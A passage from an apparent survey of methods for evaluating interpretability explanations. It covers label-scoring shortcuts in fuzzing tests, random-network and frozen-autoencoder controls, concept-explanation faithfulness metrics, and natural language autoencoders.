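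These results come from single neurons in an old model, with labels from 2023, so they do not show how often current labels are wrong. Predicting when a feature is active is still different from knowing its effect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that has a detection score of only 0.6 but makes the model write words about reputation when researchers turn it up. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain by their effects than features with high ones. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore tests labels on effects as well. A judge reads a label and three sets of generated texts, then picks the set it thinks the model wrote while the feature was turned up.

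### Scoring well without reading the label

If the answers to a fuzzing test can be guessed from how the test was built, a high score is weak evidence that the labels are good. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in the tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for labels of language-model features. Chen used 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and 1,001 fuzzing runs in which language models had judged the features' labels.

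Each feature has twenty windows of text in which it is active. Neuronpedia cuts each 17-token window around the token where the activation peaks, so the peak falls on the central, ninth token in 91.3% of windows. The central token is almost always marked, because the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's maximum.

The feature is inactive in the five negative windows, so they have no peak to mark. The software marks random positions instead, but it restarts the random-number generator from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in every negative window of a run, and almost never in the centre.

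Because of this, a rule that answers "yes" if the ninth token has a mark and "no" otherwise reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label or the words in the window. The language-model scorers, which did read the labels, averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer the version. An error there would change only where the marks fall in the negative windows. If their positions were truly random, about 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would hit the centre 21% of the time. The rule would then reject 79% of the negatives instead of nearly all of them. It would still accept about 96% of the positives, so its score would be close to

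$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.96 + 0.79) \approx 0.88 .$$

Chen's own calculation gives 0.880. This is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be due to chance.

The number of marks in a window is another cue, and it does not depend on the seed. Negative windows have 3.6 marks on average and positive windows have 1.9, because the software counts active tokens differently for each. Counting the marks alone gives a score of 0.969.

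The cues vary with the software. The table includes newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma-2-2B and tests that Chen built with the current version of Delphi, EleutherAI's program.

| Test data | Answer "yes" if | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | The centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | The number of marks differs from that in negatives | 0.969 | 0.838 |
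| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | The centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | The number of marks differs from that in negatives | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current Delphi, 50 features | The 25th of 32 tokens has no mark | 0.978 | No stored runs |

The Gemma windows are not centred on the peak, so the centre rule is almost useless, but the number of marks still reveals the answer. Separately, Delphi's test was not fully held out, because ten of the 50 active test examples for every feature were also among those used to write its label.

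#### How much the marks can reveal

Chen gives a limit for every rule that uses only the marks. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in positive and negative windows. The total variation distance, $\text{TV}(P_+, P_-)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes. Then

$$\text{BA} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big).$$

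If the centre is marked in 96% of positive windows and in no negative windows, the distance for this one property is 0.96 and the limit is 0.98. If marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of window, the distance is zero and no such rule can beat 0.5. A fair fuzzing test could therefore give each negative window the marks of a randomly chosen positive window. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test it.

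The position of the peak also affects simulation scores. In a set of 25 windows of 17 tokens, a feature might fire with equal strength on the centre token of 20 windows and nowhere else. A rule that predicts 1 for every centre token and 0 for all others would then have a correlation of 0.89 with the true activations. Real features fit this pattern less closely, but the rule still averages 0.732 on the 500 features.

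In OpenAI's original test data, the activation peaks have no fixed position, but the files list the five most activating texts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for all other tokens gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it cannot have used this cue. The comparison shows that a score of 0.160 requires little skill at predicting activations on individual tokens.

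### Natural windows and shuffled labels

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new windows of 64 tokens from web pages, with the peak at a random position. Each of 49 features had five such windows and usually five random ones. Chen then ran the simulation test with two scorers: Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model.

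Each scorer also predicted activations from a shuffled label taken from a different feature. The texts and activations stayed the same, so any score that remains cannot come from the label's meaning.

| Predictor | Stored windows, real label | Natural windows, real label | Natural windows, shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.478 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.386 | 0.194 | 0.019 |
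| Centre rule, without a label | 0.720 | 0.003 | – |

On the stored windows, both models do worse than a rule that ignores the label. On the natural windows, that rule is useless and both models clearly depend on the label. These figures are correlations, so Jev's 0.331 cannot be compared with the balanced accuracy of 0.838 in fuzzing.

The natural windows still mix active and random texts, so a scorer could raise its score somewhat by guessing which texts are active. That accounts for only 0.045 of Jev's score. The other 0.285 comes from predicting which tokens within a window activate the feature.

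#### Are the published scores wrong?

The language models used as scorers rarely followed the centre cue when it gave the wrong answer, although the stored runs for the first 50 features contain only 16 such items per scorer. In eleven of them, the feature was active but the centre had no mark, and the scorers correctly answered "yes" in nine or ten. In the other five, the centre had a mark but the feature was inactive, and all the scorers correctly answered "no". It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks, since their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks also worked well.

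Jev's scores on stored and natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test Chen planned in advance did not show that the cue changes which features look best explained. However, 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the natural windows. Some of that drop may come from the longer windows and the different mix of texts.

The labels may well be good. On the first 50 features, in a detection test without any marks, Jev scored 0.803 with the real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones. Chen's result undermines the stored fuzzing scores as evidence, because a false label could get the same score. Each score should therefore be reported with two others from the same items, one from the best rule that ignores the label and one from the same scorer with shuffled labels.

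The cue does more harm when a model is trained on the stored windows. Chen trained a small scorer on them, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. An identical model trained without any labels reached 0.438, which is 83% as high. On natural windows, the correlation for the scorer trained with labels fell to 0.193.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), as Chen summarises it, found that the choice of corpus and the random draw of examples change which features score highest, and affect label scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder does.

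### Finding out where a label went wrong

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Rewriting the label helps only in the first case. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool that helps people tell the two cases apart, and tested it on 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B.

Three language models label each feature independently, and each label gets a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score based on text similarity. A person then works through the features in three stages:

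1. Compare similar features, and set aside pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. Decide whether the labels fit the texts that activate the feature.
3. If they do not, decide whether the labels missed a pattern in the spelling or grammar, missed a pattern in the topic or tone, or had no pattern to find ("noisy activation").

Comparing features in pairs can reveal errors that no test of a single label would show. For example, one feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second feature, correctly labelled "references to 'state'". Someone who used the first feature to find every word beginning with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

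Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool, sorting 88, 85 and 106 features by hand into final categories. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels and 43% to 46% were noisy. If that is right, most failures come from the sparse autoencoder, and better prompts for the labelling models would not fix them.

The percentages are rough, because more than 99% of the decisions came from the classifiers. Kim and colleagues compared the decisions with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, the average of the $F_1$ scores for the five categories.

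| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's decisions | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, decisions by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's decisions only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts together | 0.62 |

Much of the large apparent gain from teamwork in the combined result comes from the choice of features. The reference set contains only features that at least one expert had sorted by hand, so the group hardly needed the classifiers there. The score of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence of how well the group did on the other 16,000 features. The reference set also leans towards difficult cases, because the tool is designed to send those to the experts.

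The clearest benefit was in recognising noisy features. Individual experts identified 67% to 87% of them, while automatic scoring identified only 10% and counted 58% as well explained. A label can evidently get a fairly good score on a feature in which people see no pattern.

People also make mistakes when judging labels. One expert, who read the labels before the texts, looked for the word "missing" in one feature's examples and at first rejected the label, because the texts expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the texts first did not make this mistake.

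### Features that respond to several concepts

Some features that look noisy may respond to several clear concepts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these might need their own category. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature five labels instead of one. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the 1% with the highest average activation, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster.

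OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but PRISM later gave it labels that include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a".

To test a label, a language model writes texts that fit it, and the AUC measures how reliably these texts activate the neuron more than ordinary texts do. The table gives averages for neurons in GPT-2 XL. In the control, each neuron gets labels that PRISM wrote for other neurons.

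| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, randomly reassigned | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single labels by Bills and colleagues scored 0.64. Comparing this with PRISM's 0.85 would be unfair, because PRISM's figure is for the best of five labels and so benefits from luck. Even the best of five random labels scores 0.65, slightly more than one label written for the right neuron. PRISM's average label is no better than a single label.

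Better evidence for several concepts comes from the labels that were not the best. If the best label averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four must average

$$\frac{5 \times 0.65 - 0.85}{4} = 0.60 ,$$

compared with 0.49 in the control. The additional labels therefore seem to contain some real information, but not much. PRISM always makes five clusters, so a neuron with one concept will get five labels too, and some of them may be near-duplicates or describe accidental groupings.

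PRISM did worse on sparse autoencoders. For features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, its best label had an AUC of 0.54 and its average label 0.43, while an earlier method with one label reached 0.58. One possible reason is that PRISM selects texts of 512 tokens by their average activation. A feature that fires strongly on a single word barely raises that average, so PRISM may never give the labelling model the texts that would best reveal the feature's meaning.

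## Explanations obtained from random concepts, random dictionaries and random networks

Chen's shuffled labels randomized only the words of an explanation. Other experiments randomize the concepts, the dictionary of features or the network itself. If a method scores equally well when the thing it explains is random, its score is not evidence about the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give similarly plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

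How much a score tells us depends on how often noise achieves it:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned} \mid \text{high score})}{P(\text{artefact} \mid \text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{artefact})} \times \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{artefact})} .$$

Suppose a feature is equally likely to be something the network learned or an artefact. If 80% of learned features and 10% of artefacts score highly, a high score raises the probability that the feature was learned from 50% to 89%. If instead 75% of artefacts score highly, the probability rises only to 52%.

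The claim that such a control tests depends on which part is random:

| Random part | Part left intact | Claim that equal scores would undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and their importances | The classifier | The explanation accounts for the classifier's output |
| The dictionary's directions or firing patterns | The language model | The autoencoder found the model's own features |
| The network's weights | The text | The network learned these features in training |

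### Objections to deletion tests

Researchers often test whether a classifier uses a concept by removing the concept and measuring how far the prediction falls. ConEx blanked out regions of the picture, and Akash and colleagues deleted directions from the activations. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust such tests.

It is unclear how to delete a concept. Deletion should remove all of the concept and nothing else. Most tests paint the region grey or set an activation to zero, but a grey patch over a duck's bill also changes the outline of its head, and a concept may still be present when its activation is zero.

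Deletion can also produce inputs or activations unlike any that occur naturally, and a non-linear network may respond to these unpredictably. Suppose a concept's activation $a$ lies between 3 and 6 on every real picture, and the classifier's "duck" score contains the term $-\max(0,\, 2 - a)$. The concept never affects the score of a real picture through this term, because the term is always zero there. But setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 2, so a deletion test would rate the concept as important.

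For sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a more careful edit. If a test replaces the activations $h$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction, it also removes everything that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. With $z$ and $z'$ as the feature activations before and after the deletion, and $D$ as the matrix of feature directions, the edit

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

changes only the deleted feature's contribution. It avoids mixing the deletion with reconstruction error, but $h'$ may still be unlike any natural activation.

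Kumar and Ahuja do not run deletion tests in their experiments, so they do not measure how often such tests mislead. Their objections weaken the evidence from results like those for ConEx, but do not show that the results are wrong.

### Predicting the output from the explanation

Instead of deleting anything, Kumar and Ahuja check whether the explanation is enough to work out the classifier's output. They study methods that find $K$ directions $V_i$ in the activations for each class $i$ and give each direction an importance $\alpha_{i,k}$. Let $P(h; V_i)_k$ be the amount of concept $k$ that the method finds in the activations $h$. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the score of class $i$ as a weighted sum,

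$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k ,$$

with a further sum over image positions if the network has not already combined them. Kumar and Ahuja chose such a simple formula because it stands for the mental arithmetic a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. A complicated formula could be more accurate, but the reader would then need an explanation of the formula.

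The formula also matches the classifier's last layer. Apart from a constant, that layer computes the score of class $i$ from a weight vector $f_i$ as

$$h \cdot f_i = \|f_i\| \left(h \cdot \frac{f_i}{\|f_i\|}\right).$$

The layer itself is therefore an explanation with one concept per class, whose direction is $f_i/\|f_i\|$ and whose importance is $\|f_i\|$.

SURF reports two errors over all classes. The logit error is the average absolute difference between $y_i$, the classifier's real score, and $\hat y_i$. The probability error first converts both sets of scores into probabilities $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$, then takes

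$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i| ,$$

averaged over pictures. If the classifier gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2.

Two earlier measures come from ICE and ConceptSHAP, which are methods for discovering concepts. ICE's measure converts the concept amounts back into activations and runs the original last layer on them, while ConceptSHAP's trains a small network to do the conversion. Neither measure uses the importances, so an explanation could rank its concepts in reverse order and get the same score.

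#### Perfect and random explanations

To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of an image classifier whose relative quality they knew. The perfect explanation uses the last layer's directions and importances. The second uses the same directions with random importances, and the fully random explanation uses random directions and random importances. Each cell gives the share of pictures on which the explanation implies the same top class as the classifier, followed by the probability error.

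| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% / 0.865 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.6% / 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP's, other training loss | 6.1% / 0.883 | 6.1% / 0.883 | 6.1% / 0.883 |
| ICE's | 100% / 0 | 100% / 0 | 3.3% / 0.882 |
| SURF | 100% / 0 | 97.5% / 0.862 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure put the explanations in the wrong order, with 97.6% agreement for the fully random one and 9.0% for the perfect one. A trained network can probably recover the class from random directions, as the last layer of a bottleneck can from random words, which would explain the random explanation's high score. It would not explain the perfect explanation's low score, and the version trained with a different loss failed on all three explanations, so poor training may be part of the problem. The logit error did distinguish the random explanation from the perfect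 one, at 168 compared with 2.0.

ICE's measure gave perfect scores even with random importances, because its formula does not include importances. SURF detected the random importances only through its error measures. The top class still matched on 97.5% of pictures, so top-class agreement, a common way to report faithfulness, is nearly useless for checking importances.

SURF's success is partly built in, because its formula copies the last layer and that layer's weights must therefore give zero error. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, but the older measures fail it.

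### Which discovery methods fail

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts without labels, using five concepts per class. The table gives the results for the same Caltech-101 image classifier and repeats the fully random explanation for comparison.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
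| ConceptSHAP | Training concepts to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | Subspaces instead of single directions | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces found with a segmentation model | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned dictionary | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
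| Fully random explanation | – | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 |

By these errors, CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT are about as bad as a random explanation or worse. CRAFT did fairly well in the deletion tests by Akash and colleagues, though on different pictures. The sparse autoencoder did best here, but on a classifier of facial attributes it reached 82% accuracy, well below MCD's 97%. For age estimation, its predictions differed from the network's by an average of 3.7 years, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO.

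Kumar and Ahuja blame much of the failure on how most of the methods find concepts. These methods look for the concepts of "cat" only in pictures of cats, but a faithful explanation must also reproduce the low "cat" score of a picture of a dog. Adding concepts steadily reduced the errors of MCD and HU-MCD until they levelled off, but barely reduced or increased those of CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO.

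The test may be harsh on methods whose importances were never meant as multipliers. CRAFT gets its importances from a sensitivity analysis, and ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values, which divide credit among concepts. Suppose a method ranks every concept correctly but halves all the importances, which halves the predicted class scores. If the top class out of 101 should have a score of 10 and the others zero, its probability falls from 0.995 to 0.597, a probability error of 0.40. But scale cannot explain all of the error. The rank correlation between the real and predicted scores is unaffected by rescaling, and it was only 0.09 for ICE and 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder.

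SURF also tests only the final layer, where little of the computation is left. A faithful explanation of that layer may show how much "pointed ears" adds to the "cat" score, but not how the network detects pointed ears. At earlier layers, the relation between the concepts and the output is non-linear, so the formula no longer applies. A faithful explanation can also be uninformative. The perfect explanation is circular, because it only identifies the direction that the classifier uses to recognise cats.

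### Dictionaries with random parts

The sparse autoencoder's good results in that table do not establish that the network itself uses the features it found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether autoencoders recover the true features of artificial activations, where those features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and counted how many true directions had a close match in each autoencoder's dictionary.

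When all directions were equally common, three of the autoencoders (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. TopK, which activates a fixed number of features on every input, found 99.9%. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

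A small example shows how reconstruction can succeed without recovery. Suppose the true directions in a plane are up, down, left and right, and the dictionary contains the four diagonals. The dictionary can rebuild "right" exactly as

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1),$$

and it can rebuild any other vector from two neighbouring diagonals. The reconstruction is perfect, yet the best cosine between a true direction and a diagonal is only 0.71.

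TopK's success may depend on knowing how many features are active, which nobody knows for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the directions with 20 active features per input but 23.4% with 50.

#### Freezing one half of the autoencoder

No list of true features exists for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or the decoder is partly random. The three baselines are:

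- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and fixed, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when features fire are random and fixed, while the thresholds and directions can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary autoencoder train. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved.

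The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a text's sentiment or programming language, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

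| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features of each version. The same model then used each label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature; half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. One feature, from either a soft-frozen or a frozen-encoder autoencoder, got a label about kindness and other positive traits.

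They conclude that the baselines match the trained autoencoders and that the usual scores cannot be used to verify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The first claim is too strong. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, the trained version explained significantly more variance every time, and it was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

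#### How random are the baselines?

Labels describe when a feature fires, and both decoder baselines learn this freely, so it is unsurprising that labels still fit soft-frozen features. The frozen encoder is the better control for labels because it makes the firing patterns random. About 30% of its features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, which is well above what one would expect from noise but far below the share for the trained autoencoder.

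The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within reach of any starting point. But a feature can get partway there. If $w$ is the starting direction and $u$ is a true direction at right angles to it, the constraint allows

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u ,$$

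which has a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a lot about the model. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the cosine with $u$ can reach only 0.31, and the scores fell slightly, to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

The editing score needs a different baseline of about 0.5, because it averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, and an edit that did nothing would get about half. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. Both scores are so close to 0.5 that they are very weak evidence about either version. On Gemma's middle layer, the trained version scored 0.72, while the frozen decoder scored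 0.55, which is only slightly better than doing nothing.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. The frozen decoder's best single feature predicted the concept nearly as well as the trained autoencoder's, perhaps because at least one of 73,728 features will usually happen to track the concept. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated that concept.

### Networks with random weights

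Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the autoencoder alone and randomised the language model. They used Pythia, a family of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- Pythia before any training
- a version with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
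- a similar version that keeps the trained word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- a control with trained weights in which every token gets a fresh random vector each time it occurs

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and then judged whether marked words fit a label (the fuzzing test). In the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

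Heap and colleagues print examples for two features picked at random from every fourth layer. The ten from layers 0 to 16 have an average AUC of 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the random network with trained word vectors and 0.51 for the control. Ten features are too few to tell whether the trained network is better than the random one.

Some of the labels with high scores are wrong, in both kinds of network:

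| Network | What activates the feature in the examples | Label, in short | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "record" | The word "record" | 0.969 |
| Random | "hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.917 |
| Random | The end of words such as "haunted" and "undaunted" | The word fragment "ol" | 0.926 |
| Trained | The start of names such as "Kreber" | Words starting with "Re" that suggest repetition or return | 0.961 |
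| Trained | Parts of names such as "Jolie" and "Dunham" | Parts of surnames | 0.900 |

Chen found cues in the tests of a later version of the program that Heap and colleagues used, so similar cues may have raised the scores of the wrong labels. Whatever the reason, a score above 0.9 did not guarantee a correct label, even in the trained network.

#### Why a random network has features with clear labels

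A random network can keep structure that is already in its input. Suppose each word vector $x$ is a combination of a few directions, $x = Dz$ plus noise, where $D$ contains the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise} .$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "record" in the output for the same reason it could find one in the input. The control's scores fell to chance once the same word no longer had the same vector, which fits this account. Real networks are not linear, and in Heap and colleagues' simulations a small random network seemed to make its input sparser. They do not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

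The label scores also did not reflect a large difference between the networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy, which Tapli and colleagues applied to concept scores, to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "record" has an entropy of zero. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. It stayed low in the random networks, where features with high entropy tended to have poor labels. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate labels, such as the feature for surnames.

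Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction because a meaningless feature can also fire on many words, as the control's features did. It is useful only together with the label score.

#### Features that fire on random text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, randomise the text instead of the network. They call a feature "fake", or hallucinated, if it fires on more than 10% of samples of random tokens. They suspected that such features come from training autoencoders on text unlike anything the model has learned, so they trained autoencoders on text the model itself had written. This lowered the share of fake features in five of seven models, compared with training on web text.

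The shares were all small, between 0.03% and 0.60%. In an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B, the number of fake features fell from about 90 to 68. The definition also misses the features that Heap and colleagues found. A feature for one word in a 50,000-word vocabulary would fire on only about 1% of random 512-token sequences, so it would count as genuine even if it came from an untrained network. Cho and colleagues did not check whether their fake features were harder to interpret than the rest.

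### What a failed control leaves standing

The feature for "record" in a random network fires on that word, and its label correctly predicts when, so the label is not a hallucination about the text. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing a simple computation, in which the network passes its input along. Such a label can therefore be accurate without being evidence that training taught a network anything about records.

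Equal average scores also do not mean that every feature of a trained network is an artefact. In the formula at the start of this section, a score that learned features and artefacts reach equally often leaves the odds that a feature is learned unchanged. The feature for surnames is more likely to be learned than the one for "Kre", even though its label has a lower score. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues similarly replaced their paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, with a 2026 title that faults the metrics.

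The control does not fail everywhere. Label scores for random networks were relatively low in the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer. They also cite work on chess models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, unlike many words, are not necessarily rare in the input. If so, a random network is an especially demanding control for language, where the input alone provides thousands of easily named features.

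A control that fails in one setting therefore still needs to be run in another. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new autoencoder, on the same data and with several random starts, and comparing them separately on each measure. Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so for a model of that size, training time is a weak reason to leave the baselines out.

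## Translating a model's activations directly into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates a whole activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English, without a feature dictionary or feature labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar design.

### From a vector to text and back

An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The activation verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the activation reconstructor predicts the activation from those words.

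The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces the placeholder's word vector with the activation $h$, rescaled to a suitable length, and the verbalizer writes a text $z$. The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer where $h$ came from. It reads $z$, and a small learned map turns its activations at the last token into an estimate, $\text{AR}(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error

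$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big],$$

with every activation scaled to length 1. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \bar h\|_2^2\big]} .$$

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

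Without initial training on this task, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 writes the first training examples. It reads passages that break off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The last item in each summary must describe the end of the passage. Claude is prompted to say what the model must be "thinking about", but it sees only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about the model's internal state. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

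Reinforcement learning then takes over, and Claude's summaries are no longer needed. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2 .$$

If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its errors, and a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its initial way of writing. The finished NLAs have an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

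The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without Claude's summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the later NLAs encode hidden information in their wording by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their paragraphs. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the meaning of the text, though what the text says can still be false.

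### How often the text is wrong

Invented details are easy to spot when they concern the passage the target model was reading. For a couplet about a carrot, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. To study them, they ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into claims and checked them.

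Claims about the theme of a text were correct more often than claims about specifics. Researchers who later repeated the training on another model report that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

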